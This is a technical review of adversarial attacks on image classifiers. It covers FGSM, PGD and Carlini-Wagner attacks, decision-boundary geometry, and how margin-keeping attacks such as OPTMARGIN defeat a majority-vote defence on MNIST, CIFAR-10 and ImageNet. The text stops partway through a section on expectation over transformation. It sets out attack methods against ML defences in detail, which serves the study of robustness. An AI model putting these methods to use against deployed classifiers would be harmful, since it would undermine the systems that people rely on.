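# Why small-ball defences against adversarial examples fail: attacks that keep a margin, and the decision boundaries around an input

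## Classifiers, adversarial examples and distance in many dimensions

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "deer" or "horse". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would not. The unaltered picture is called the benign example, and the size of the change is called the distortion. Much of the research uses two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

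Many early adversarial examples were fragile, and a little random noise often restored the correct label. This suggested small-ball defences, which perturb the input slightly several times and check whether the classifier's answer changes. They test the model only in a small neighbourhood around the input, so an attacker can respond by pushing the example a little deeper into the wrong class. How much deeper it must go, and how much distortion this adds, depends on geometry, which is counterintuitive in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

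### Images as points, classes as regions

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072. Listed in a fixed order, these values are the coordinates of a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. For each point, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the label. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 without changing their order. Since every point gets a label, the classifier divides the whole space into class regions.

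The label changes at the decision boundary, which Mickisch, Assion and colleagues define as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). In a space of d dimensions, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions. The shortest path from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017), and the length of that path is the input's margin.

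Computing the margin exactly is intractable for deep networks, so researchers run an attack and measure how far it moves the input before the classification changes. This distance is an upper bound on the margin, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Mickisch and colleagues used the DeepFool attack, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. They found that ordinary training brings the boundary closer to the images, and that naturally misclassified images lie closer to it, on average, than correctly classified ones. The second finding is a problem for any defence that flags inputs near a boundary as suspicious, since some of those inputs will be natural images that the network misclassified.

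### Measuring distortion

The L2 distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The RMS (root-mean-square) distance is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values, so it describes the typical change per value and does not grow just because the image is bigger.

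Papers use different names and scales for distance, so comparing their numbers directly can be misleading. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use "root-mean-square" as another name for plain L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, report true RMS distances, on a 0-to-1 scale for MNIST but a 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. Their average CIFAR-10 distortion for one attack is 0.824. Dividing by 255 and multiplying by √3,072 (about 55.4) converts this to an L2 distance of about 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. By the same conversion, an attack that moves every value by 8 out of 255 covers an L2 distance of 1.74, nearly ten times as far. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

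### Three attacks

All three attacks below use gradients. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an input with a known label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

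x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the step size. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain its success with a linear model, which sums the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε times the average weight size times the number of values. The total effect therefore grows with the dimension, even though no value changes by more than ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise is much less effective because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

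Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first fix a set of allowed changes, usually all those with L∞ size up to ε. The attack starts at a random point in that set and repeatedly takes a small signed gradient step, projecting the result back into the set if it falls outside. For each of five images per dataset, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They also train networks on PGD examples, a defence known as adversarial training.

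FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack looks for the smallest change that works. For a target class t, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, so f measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest other logit. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. A change of variables keeps the pixel values in range, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds. He and colleagues use an untargeted version, in which any wrong class counts as a success.

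The confidence parameter κ (kappa) determines where the search stops. When κ = 0, f is positive while another class leads, and closing the gap lowers it. Once the target class catches up with the leading class, f reaches 0 and can go no lower. Moving further into the target region would add distortion without reducing f, so the optimiser settles just over the boundary. Choosing the smallest c that works also tends to keep the result near the boundary, because it puts as much weight as possible on staying close to the original. He and colleagues call this low-confidence version OPTBRITTLE.

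With κ = 40, the optimiser keeps changing the input until the target class leads by 40 logits. This confidence margin is a gap between scores, and it does not correspond to a fixed distance from the decision boundary, because the scale of the logits varies between networks. When Carlini and Wagner trained a network by defensive distillation (a defence they went on to break), the average total size of its logits was 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. A lead of 40 is therefore much harder to reach on the ordinary network than on the distilled one.

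The attack also shows how loose an upper bound on the margin can be. On one CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's version of DeepFool needed a mean L2 change of 0.85, and their own attack needed 0.17.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines this knowledge to include the network's architecture, its weights and any other information the attack needs. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence. Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network and call this realistic because an attacker without that access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the real target.

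An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence it faces. An attacker who does not know about a small-ball defence has good reason to run the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, which keeps distortion low but leaves almost no margin. One who knows about the defence will accept more distortion to gain some margin. Good performance against only the first attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Even a nominally adaptive test can be too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation.

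### Noise beside a flat boundary

A simple model gives a first estimate of how much margin the second attacker needs. Its numbers are illustrative calculations for an idealised boundary, and real networks will differ.

Suppose that an input lies at L2 distance m from a perfectly flat boundary. Add independent random noise to every pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because movement parallel to a flat surface never crosses it. That part is a weighted sum of the individual noise values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so its standard deviation is again s. If the noise is Gaussian, the sum follows a normal distribution exactly. If the noise is uniform, it does so approximately, provided the weights are spread over many pixels. The probability of crossing is therefore

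P(cross) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number of dimensions has dropped out. It has not dropped out of the length of the noise, which is about s√d.

Region-based classification is a defence that labels an input by majority vote over random points in a small cube around it. In tests on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used uniform noise of up to 0.02 either way on each value, on the 0-to-1 scale. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115, on each value and a length of about 0.64 across the whole image.

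| Margin m (L2) | m/s | Noisy copies that cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.006 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.012 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.023 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.027 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.035 | 3 | 0.13% |

A margin of 0.027 keeps 99% of the noisy copies on the same side of the boundary, even though each copy has moved about 24 times that distance. This is because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An attacker can add this margin with little extra distortion. If a benign image is 0.18 from the boundary, roughly OPTBRITTLE's average distortion on CIFAR-10, continuing another 0.027 in the same direction adds about 15% to the distortion.

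The same geometry governs what happens when someone picks one random direction and walks along it until the label changes. Half of all directions lead away from a flat boundary and never reach it. In the other half, a step of length 1 makes progress of only about |z|/√d towards the boundary, where z is a standard normal variable. The median of |z| is 0.674, so among the directions that do cross, the median crossing distance is

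m√d / 0.674

For m = 0.2 and d = 3,072, that is about 16, so an input can have a boundary 0.2 away in the worst direction and about 16 away in a typical one. Moving 16 means an RMS change of 0.30 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so many pixel values would leave the valid range before the walk reached the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the general form of this result. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is, with high probability, the margin times √d, up to a constant factor. They extend the proof to boundaries that curve very gently, with a radius of curvature at least 5d times the margin (more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10). This condition is sufficient but may well be stricter than necessary, since they report that their estimates fit real networks closely.

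### How flat real boundaries are

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, inverted the formula to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of Gaussian-noise copies of an image, and the errors fill a half-space (everything on the far side of a flat boundary), then the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where σ is the noise level. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away.

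To check the prediction, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs), some trained normally, some trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially. Most images fell close to the line that the half-space model predicts. Two-dimensional slices through the input space often looked like half-spaces too, with the errors found with noise and with PGD in the same connected region.

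The fit is loose for individual images. In one ImageNet slice, the model predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 and a targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack reached a different class at only 0.024. A prediction based on one class's error rate is a poor guide to how near some other class may be. In a CIFAR-10 slice, the model predicted an error at 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. The paper gives the error rate there as 0.21%, for which the formula yields about 0.115. The printed 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Either way, the error was farther away than the model predicts.

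Of the networks that Ford and colleagues plotted, the adversarially trained one lay furthest from the line, on the side of greater distances. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern at all. Its training made it more resistant to small adversarial changes but not to noise, which could not happen if its boundaries were flat. There is also some doubt about how linear ordinary networks are in the directions that attackers use. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones, which goes against the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target logit rises almost linearly from the benign image to the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since the logit may have many small kinks along the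 path and still rise almost linearly overall.

Small-ball defences, though, depend most on the boundary around the adversarial example, which the flat model cannot fully describe. If that boundary were flat, fewer than half of the noisy copies would cross it, however small the margin, and a majority vote over enough copies would always confirm the wrong label. A vote can correct an adversarial example only where the boundary bends around it. A slight bend is enough, because the noise moves the copies so far sideways. If the wrong class fills a ball of radius 7.6 and the example sits 0.027 inside its surface, the CIFAR-10 noise above already puts about half of the copies outside the ball. With a smaller ball, most of them land outside. Measurements by He and colleagues around OPTBRITTLE examples are consistent with this, since they show the original class beginning a short distance away in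 most directions.

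## A majority vote in a small hypercube: region-based classification

Region-based classification grew out of a measurement on a single picture. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, picked a handwritten zero at random from the MNIST test images and used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to make nine adversarial versions, one aimed at each of the other digits. They did the same with two variants of the attack, which minimise the L∞ distance and the L0 distance (the number of pixels changed).

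They drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around each picture, in which every pixel value could vary by up to 0.3 in either direction, and recorded the network's label for each point. The network labelled almost all the points around the benign zero as zeros. It also labelled a majority of the points around most of the adversarial versions as zeros, although it gave the adversarial versions themselves other labels. One picture is weak evidence for a defence, but the result suggested a simple one, which they then tested more widely.

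### How the defence works

The defence leaves the trained network as it is and changes only how the network is used. To classify an input x:

1. Take the hypercube of all images whose every pixel value lies within r of the corresponding value in x and within the valid range from 0 to 1.
2. Draw m points uniformly at random from this cube.
3. Run the network on each point.
4. Return the label that comes up most often.

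Cao and Gong call r the "length" of the cube, though by their definition it is half the side. The cube around an adversarial example never reaches the true class if r is too small, and the cubes around benign images extend into wrong classes if it is too large. They set r using 5,000 benign validation images and no adversarial ones, because a defender may not have access to the attacker's examples. Starting at r = 0, they raise r in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote is at least as accurate on these images as the network alone. They keep the last value that passes, because a larger cube forces an attacker to move further from the boundary to win the vote.

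The search gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10. With m = 1,000, every classification takes a thousand runs of the network. Cao and Gong offer only experimental evidence of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) later proved a robustness guarantee for classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

### Results against minimal attacks

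With the vote, accuracy on benign test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The vote reduced the success rate of the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and from 100% to 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

Cao and Gong also tested defensive distillation and adversarial training, and the same attack succeeded against both 100% of the time. However, they used a weak version of adversarial training, with DeepFool examples, because generating Carlini-Wagner examples for the whole MNIST training set would have taken 15 to 20 days on their machine.

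A targeted attack counts as a success here only if the vote returns the class the attacker chose, so an attack can fail even when the vote returns a wrong label. For the untargeted version of the attack, Cao and Gong reused the nine targeted examples made from each image and counted a success if the vote gave any of them a wrong label. This version succeeded on 19% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. If only 0.2% of the targeted MNIST attempts reached their target, those attempts can account for at most 1.8% of images. For most of the 19%, the vote must therefore have returned a wrong class other than the target.

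In an independent test, He and colleagues got similar results on MNIST and worse results on CIFAR-10. They ran the vote with 100 samples per input on untargeted OPTBRITTLE examples, and it recovered the correct label for 95% of them on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images fell from 96% to 93%. They took r from Cao and Gong instead of fitting it to their own network, and they tested only 100 images, so the drop may mean little.

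### What the vote implies about the boundary

If the decision boundary were flat, at least half of the noisy copies of even a minimal adversarial example would fall in the wrong class, so the attack would win the vote at least half the time. The observed success rate on CIFAR-10 is 2.6%, which means that the wrong class fills clearly less than half of the cube around nearly all of these examples.

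A narrow wrong-class region would have this effect. If the example sits where two flat boundaries meet at a right angle, only a quarter of the copies fall in the wrong class, and with three such boundaries only an eighth do. But a curve much gentler than the ball of radius 7.6 considered earlier is also enough. If the example sits on the surface of a ball of radius R, the surface falls away by about L²/(2R) over the length L of the noise. For the CIFAR-10 noise and a radius of 50, roughly 260 times the attack's average distortion, the drop is 0.004. That is about a third of the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the boundary, and it leaves only 36% of the copies inside the ball. The vote's success is therefore good evidence that the boundary bends, but poor evidence that the wrong-class region is small. In this example the attacker could win back the majority by moving 0.004 further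 in.

The MNIST results are harder to interpret because the noise is biased towards brightening pixels. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with value 0, and the cube is cut off at the limits of the valid range, so the noise can only brighten these pixels, by 0.15 on average. Over 600 black pixels, this shifts the centre of the sampled points by an L2 distance of about 3.7 in a fixed direction. The attack's average distortion is 2.01, so a shift that large could move most of the sampled points across even a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10 the noise is so small that the limits should seldom cut it off, so those results are better evidence of curvature.

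### Attacks with larger distortion

Cao and Gong noticed that the attacks that looked worst on an undefended network tended to do best against the vote. Their results for targeted attacks show this. Two of the attacks have not come up earlier in this report: IGSM, which repeats small FGSM steps, and JSMA, which changes one or two pixel values at a time. Distortion is averaged over the examples that succeed on the undefended network, using the measure that each attack tries to keep small.

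| Targeted attack | MNIST distortion | Success against vote | CIFAR-10 distortion | Success against vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 2.01 | 0.2% | 0.192 | 2.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.188 | 0.1% | 0.007 | 2.7% |
| IGSM (L∞) | 0.183 | 0.1% | 0.008 | 29% |
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.276 | 11% | 0.024 | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 18.8 | 19.1% | 30.5 | 6.3% |
| JSMA (L0) | 72.3 | 53% | 79.7 | 78% |

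FGSM had succeeded only 38% of the time on the undefended MNIST network and 72% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, so the vote stopped fewer of FGSM's examples than it might appear from the table. As an explanation, Cao and Gong speculate that an attack that uses its perturbation less efficiently leaves its examples further from the boundary.

The CIFAR-10 figures for IGSM support this. Its distortion is almost the same as the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack's, but it beat the vote about eleven times as often. A likely reason is its step size, fixed at 1/256 per pixel value. A full step covers an L2 distance of about 0.22, more than the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack needs for its whole path. An attack with steps this coarse will often land well past the boundary by accident.

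The Carlini-Wagner attack can do this on purpose through its confidence parameter κ. With κ at about 20, it fooled the majority vote on MNIST 100% of the time, and the average distortion was about 70% higher than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, a high enough κ also reached 100% success, with about twice the distortion.

Those increases overstate what an attacker has to pay, since a single κ that works for every image is higher than most images require. Cao and Gong also ran a combined attack, which tried values of κ up to 40 on each image and kept the example with the least distortion that still won the vote. It succeeded on every image in all four settings:

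| Combined L2 attack | Undefended network | Against the vote | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 2.01 | 2.65 | 32% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.35 | 1.58 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.18 | 0.26 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.11 | 0.19 | 73% |

The untargeted CIFAR-10 result also limits how far into the wrong class the examples had to go. If an attack has found the shortest way out of the correct class, moving an example another 0.08 can put it at most 0.08 inside the wrong class. The noise moves each copy about eight times that distance.

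Cao and Gong still count these results in the defence's favour, because the attacker has to add more distortion and the defender loses no benign accuracy. That is fair, but the vote achieves much less than the fall in attack success from 100% to 2.6% suggests, since a setting already built into the standard attack brings it back to 100%.

### Scaling up the perturbation

Cao and Gong assume a white-box attacker who knows the network, r and m. Attacks based on gradients cannot work on the vote directly, because its output is a label that does not change smoothly with the input. They therefore attacked the ordinary network and passed the results to the vote. Their adapted attack takes an existing adversarial example x′ and pushes it further along the same line from the benign image x:

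x″ = x + (1 + α)(x′ − x)

Values that leave the valid range go back to its nearest limit. With α = 1, the perturbation doubles.

On MNIST, the best version started from the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. It reached 50% success with 25% more distortion and peaked at 64% with the distortion doubled. On CIFAR-10, the best version started from the L∞ attack, reached 50% at α = 0.75 and peaked at 85% at α = 1.8, where the perturbation is 2.8 times its original size. The success rate fell beyond the peak, which Cao and Gong attribute to examples passing through the target region into another class. A targeted attack that does this has failed, even if the new label is also wrong.

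This adaptive attack is weak because it moves further in the direction that the original attack chose for reaching the boundary with little distortion, and that direction may not lead into the interior of the target class. Raising κ makes the optimiser search for a new direction, which probably explains why it reached 100% success on MNIST with about 70% more distortion, while moving further in the original direction reached 64% with 100% more. The 64% and 85% are the best results of one crude method, not upper bounds on what an attacker can achieve.

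### Whether larger distortions give the attacker away

Cao and Gong have two replies to the stronger attacks. The first is that some of the examples are no longer adversarial, because the change is large enough that a person would also read the picture differently. They found that a significant number of their MNIST examples for κ = 20 were hard to recognise, such as a 2 pushed towards 9 and a 4 pushed towards 0. Among the examples with doubled perturbations, a 5 no longer looked like a 5 and three other digits had nearly changed. They conclude that the true success rates are lower than the measured ones.

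This is partly convincing on MNIST, though it rests on the authors' own reading of examples made from a handful of digits, and they do not estimate how far the rates should fall. It is less convincing for the untargeted combined attack, which added only 17% to the distortion. It hardly applies to CIFAR-10, where an L2 distortion of 0.26 is an RMS change of about 1.2 per value on the 0-to-255 scale, too small to make a person mistake a deer for a horse. Even when the scaled L∞ attack was at its peak, the largest change to any value averaged no more than about 5 out of 255.

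Their second reply is that other defences can catch high-confidence examples. The conference version of their paper leaves out such attacks for this reason, and the tests with κ above 0 come from a longer version. They cite *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence built on autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce benign images. If an autoencoder reproduces an input badly, a detector rejects the input. Otherwise the classifier receives the reproduction instead. On MNIST, MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of Carlini-Wagner examples at every κ from 0 to 40. On CIFAR-10 it did so for more than 80% at every κ from 0 to 100, with a dip in the middle of the range, where the reproduction no longer repaired the examples and the detector did not yet reject them. An attacker who wants only enough margin to win a vote may well use a κ in that middle range.

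Those results assume an attacker who knows the classifier but nothing about the autoencoders, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that MagNet does worse against one who knows both. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that the attacker does not need the defender's autoencoders. The paper appeared in November 2017, a month before the conference at which Cao and Gong presented their defence. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, added a penalty for triggering the detectors, and set κ = 1 so that the examples would transfer to the defender's autoencoders. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

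The argument for ignoring high-confidence examples depended on MagNet, a detector that had worked only against attackers who did not plan for it, and on the assumption that an example with a useful margin must have a noticeably large distortion. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet alone, so a vote and a detector used together might still be harder to beat than either one. Cao and Gong suggested, as future work, reformulating the attack to produce examples that are robust to random noise, and He, Li and Song did this with OPTMARGIN.

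## OPTMARGIN: an attack that keeps a margin at low distortion

A gradient attack cannot work on the majority vote directly, so He et al. built a small imitation of the vote into their attack, OPTMARGIN. It picks 20 fixed points around the image, runs the ordinary network on each, and searches for a change that makes the network misclassify all 20. The attacker needs the network's weights and a rough idea of how much noise the defender adds, but does not need to run the vote.

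### The surrogate ensemble

Let f be the network and v a fixed vector of small changes, one per pixel value. Then f(x + v) is also a classifier, which labels an image x by applying f to a shifted copy of it. OPTMARGIN uses 20 such classifiers, f(x + v₁) to f(x + v₂₀). The vectors v₁ to v₁₉ point in random directions at right angles to one another and all have size ε. The last vector, v₂₀, is zero, which makes the last classifier the network itself. The finished example therefore also fools a defender who takes no vote. He et al. set ε to an RMS distance of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

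Each classifier contributes a Carlini-Wagner loss. If y is the correct class and Z gives the logits, the loss is

ℓᵢ(x′) = max( Z(x′ + vᵢ)_y − max over j ≠ y of Z(x′ + vᵢ)ⱼ , −κ )

He and colleagues set κ = 0, so each loss stops falling at 0, once a wrong class draws level on that copy. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′) )

The attack chooses c by a four-step binary search, with up to 1,000 optimisation steps for each value. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the vote returns any label other than the correct one, so the copies need not agree on a wrong class.

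OPTMARGIN searches for the least distortion at which all 20 copies are misclassified. The attacker sets the margin in advance by choosing ε, and the attack does not maximise it, despite its name. Once all 20 copies have crossed the boundary, every loss is 0 and only the distortion term is left. That term pulls the example back towards the benign image until one of the copies is about to return to the correct class.

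This gives the attacker more direct control than raising κ does, because ε is a distance in the input space and κ is a gap between class scores.

### Distortion

For each dataset, He and colleagues attacked one normally trained network and one adversarially trained on PGD examples. They compared OPTMARGIN with OPTBRITTLE, FGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40, which they call OPTSTRONG. The table gives the average RMS distortion of the successful examples, with the success rate against the normally trained network in brackets.

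| Attack | MNIST, normal | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTBRITTLE | 0.0732 (100%) | 0.0879 (100%) | 0.824 (100%) | 3.83 (100%) |
| OPTMARGIN | 0.158 (100%) | 0.168 (100%) | 1.13 (100%) | 4.08 (100%) |
| OPTSTRONG | 0.214 (100%) | 0.391 (28%) | 2.86 (100%) | 37.4 (73%) |
| FGSM | 0.219 (91%) | 0.221 (6%) | 8.00 (82%) | 8.00 (36%) |

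On the normally trained networks, OPTMARGIN needed 116% more distortion than OPTBRITTLE on MNIST and 37% more on CIFAR-10. The MNIST changes are visible, but the original digit is easy to read. On CIFAR-10, the typical change is about one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly increased the distortion needed to reach the boundary, but not the extra distortion needed to keep a margin. OPTBRITTLE's distortion rose from 0.824 to 3.83, while the gap between its distortion and OPTMARGIN's fell from 0.31 to 0.25. On MNIST the gap was about 0.08 on both networks.

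OPTSTRONG did badly on the adversarially trained networks because it often could not find an example with a lead of 40 logits. The official code that He and colleagues used also discards any adversarial example with a smaller lead. They acknowledge that intermediate values of κ would give lower distortion and more successes, with some loss of robustness.

That makes κ = 40 a weak baseline. Cao and Gong's combined attack, which chose κ separately for each image, is a better one. To beat the vote on CIFAR-10, its untargeted form added 0.08 to the L2 distortion, while OPTMARGIN added 0.067. The two attacks were tested on different networks, and the combined attack only had to win the vote narrowly, so the figures don't show which attack is better. But they suggest that much of OPTMARGIN's advantage over OPTSTRONG comes from keeping no more margin than the attacker needs.

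### Results against the vote

He and colleagues tested the OPTMARGIN and FGSM examples with the same 100-sample vote as the OPTBRITTLE ones, using 100 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used a sample of 450 images and the Inception-ResNet network, and they call those results preliminary. The table shows how often the vote returned the correct label.

| Network | Benign | OPTBRITTLE | OPTMARGIN | FGSM |
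|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 99% | 95% | 1% | 16% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100% | 89% | 10% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 93% | 71% | 5% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 86% | 79% | 5% | 55% |
| ImageNet, normal | 66% | 64% | 16% | 22% |

OPTMARGIN beat the vote on every network. With 100 images, an observed accuracy of 5% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 2% to 11%, so the differences among the OPTMARGIN results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mean little. The gap between 5% and 71% is far too large to be due to chance.

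On ImageNet, the vote labelled only 66% of unaltered images correctly, so its 64% accuracy on OPTBRITTLE examples means it undid nearly all of that attack's damage. Its accuracy on OPTMARGIN examples was 16%, about a quarter of its accuracy on unaltered images. OPTMARGIN was weaker here than on the smaller datasets, but its RMS distortion was only 0.00101 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.000526 for OPTBRITTLE and 0.0308 for FGSM.

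Combining the vote with adversarial training did not make it robust to OPTMARGIN. He and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the combination correctly classified only 5% of OPTMARGIN examples, compared with 79% of OPTBRITTLE examples and 55% of FGSM examples.

He et al. also compare these results with Cao and Gong's adapted attacks, which stretched an existing perturbation and succeeded less often. The comparison favours OPTMARGIN because Cao and Gong's attacks had to reach a chosen target class, while OPTMARGIN could end in any wrong class.

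### Why 20 points can beat 100 votes

He and colleagues chose vectors at right angles to each other so that a random perturbation would be likely to lie in the region between them. This is hard to take literally in 3,072 dimensions, because the nineteen vectors span only 19 of them, and a random perturbation has on average 0.6% of its squared length in that subspace. The flat-boundary model gives a better explanation.

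The following is an illustrative calculation, not a result from the paper. For a random vector of RMS size ε, the part that points straight at a flat boundary behaves like a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The example has to sit deep enough for the worst of the 19 vectors, and the largest of 19 standard normal draws averages 1.84. The extra L2 distance is therefore about

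1.84 × ε

with ε on the 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255, or 0.031, so the attack should need an extra 0.058. The vote's own noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0115 in any one direction. The margin is then five standard deviations, and fewer than one noisy copy in a million would cross back. On MNIST the same sum gives 0.55, or about 3.2 standard deviations, and fewer than one copy in a thousand would cross.

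Taking more votes doesn't help the defender, because extra samples only give a more precise estimate of the same majority. A larger cube would force the attacker to move further past the decision boundary, but Cao and Gong had already chosen the largest cube that their benign accuracy allowed. The attacker may be adding more distortion than necessary, since OPTMARGIN's vectors are 1.7 times as long as the vote's typical noise on MNIST and 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues report no results for shorter vectors.

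The table compares the model's prediction with the distortion that OPTMARGIN actually added to OPTBRITTLE's average. The ImageNet row assumes Inception-ResNet's standard input of 299 × 299 pixels. All distances are L2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset | Length of each vector | Predicted extra distance | Observed, normal network | Observed, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.4 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
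| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 0.058 | 0.25 | not tested |

The CIFAR-10 predictions are close. On both MNIST and ImageNet the attack paid more than four times the predicted amount.

### What the MNIST gap suggests

Pixel limits account for some of the MNIST gap. The attacker cannot darken the black pixels that make up most of a digit image. Suppose about half of the changes that would lead most directly into the wrong class require darkening a black pixel. The attacker then has to get the same margin from the other half, which raises the required distortion by a factor of √2, from 0.55 to about 0.78. He and colleagues do not say whether they also clip the shifted copies to the valid range. If they do, the vectors would brighten the image on average, much as the vote's noise does, and the example would have to withstand that brightening too.

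Curvature could explain the rest, since each vector moves its copy sideways by nearly the vector's full length. If the wrong class again fills a ball, a radius of about 20 would explain the whole MNIST excess of 1.8. On ImageNet, the vectors are so long that a much gentler curve, with a radius of about 680, would be enough. The small CIFAR-10 excess on the normally trained network corresponds to a radius of about 170.

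The vote's results on OPTBRITTLE examples offer a rough check on these radii. For an example right on the surface, the radii imply that almost none of the vote's noisy copies stay in the wrong class on MNIST, about 1% on ImageNet and about 46% on CIFAR-10. The vote should then recover nearly every example on the first two datasets and about four in five on CIFAR-10. It recovered 95% on MNIST, nearly every recoverable example on ImageNet, and 71% on CIFAR-10.

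That agreement is partly luck. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack added slightly less distortion than the flat model predicts, which implies that the boundary doesn't bend towards the wrong class, yet the vote recovered 79% of OPTBRITTLE examples. The calculation also uses a ball as a crude approximation of the real boundary and relies on small differences between averages. Still, a boundary that bends over the length of the noise would explain both why the vote works on minimal examples and why OPTMARGIN needs extra distortion on MNIST.

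### Fixed vectors or fresh noise

Attackers now have a general method for randomised defences, called expectation over transformation (EOT). Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, credit it to Anish Athalye and co-workers. Its aim is an example that stays adversarial across a whole distribution of random transformations, such as crops or added noise. For a defence that adds noise v, the attacker could minimise

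‖x′ − x‖² + c · E[ ℓ(x′ + v) ]

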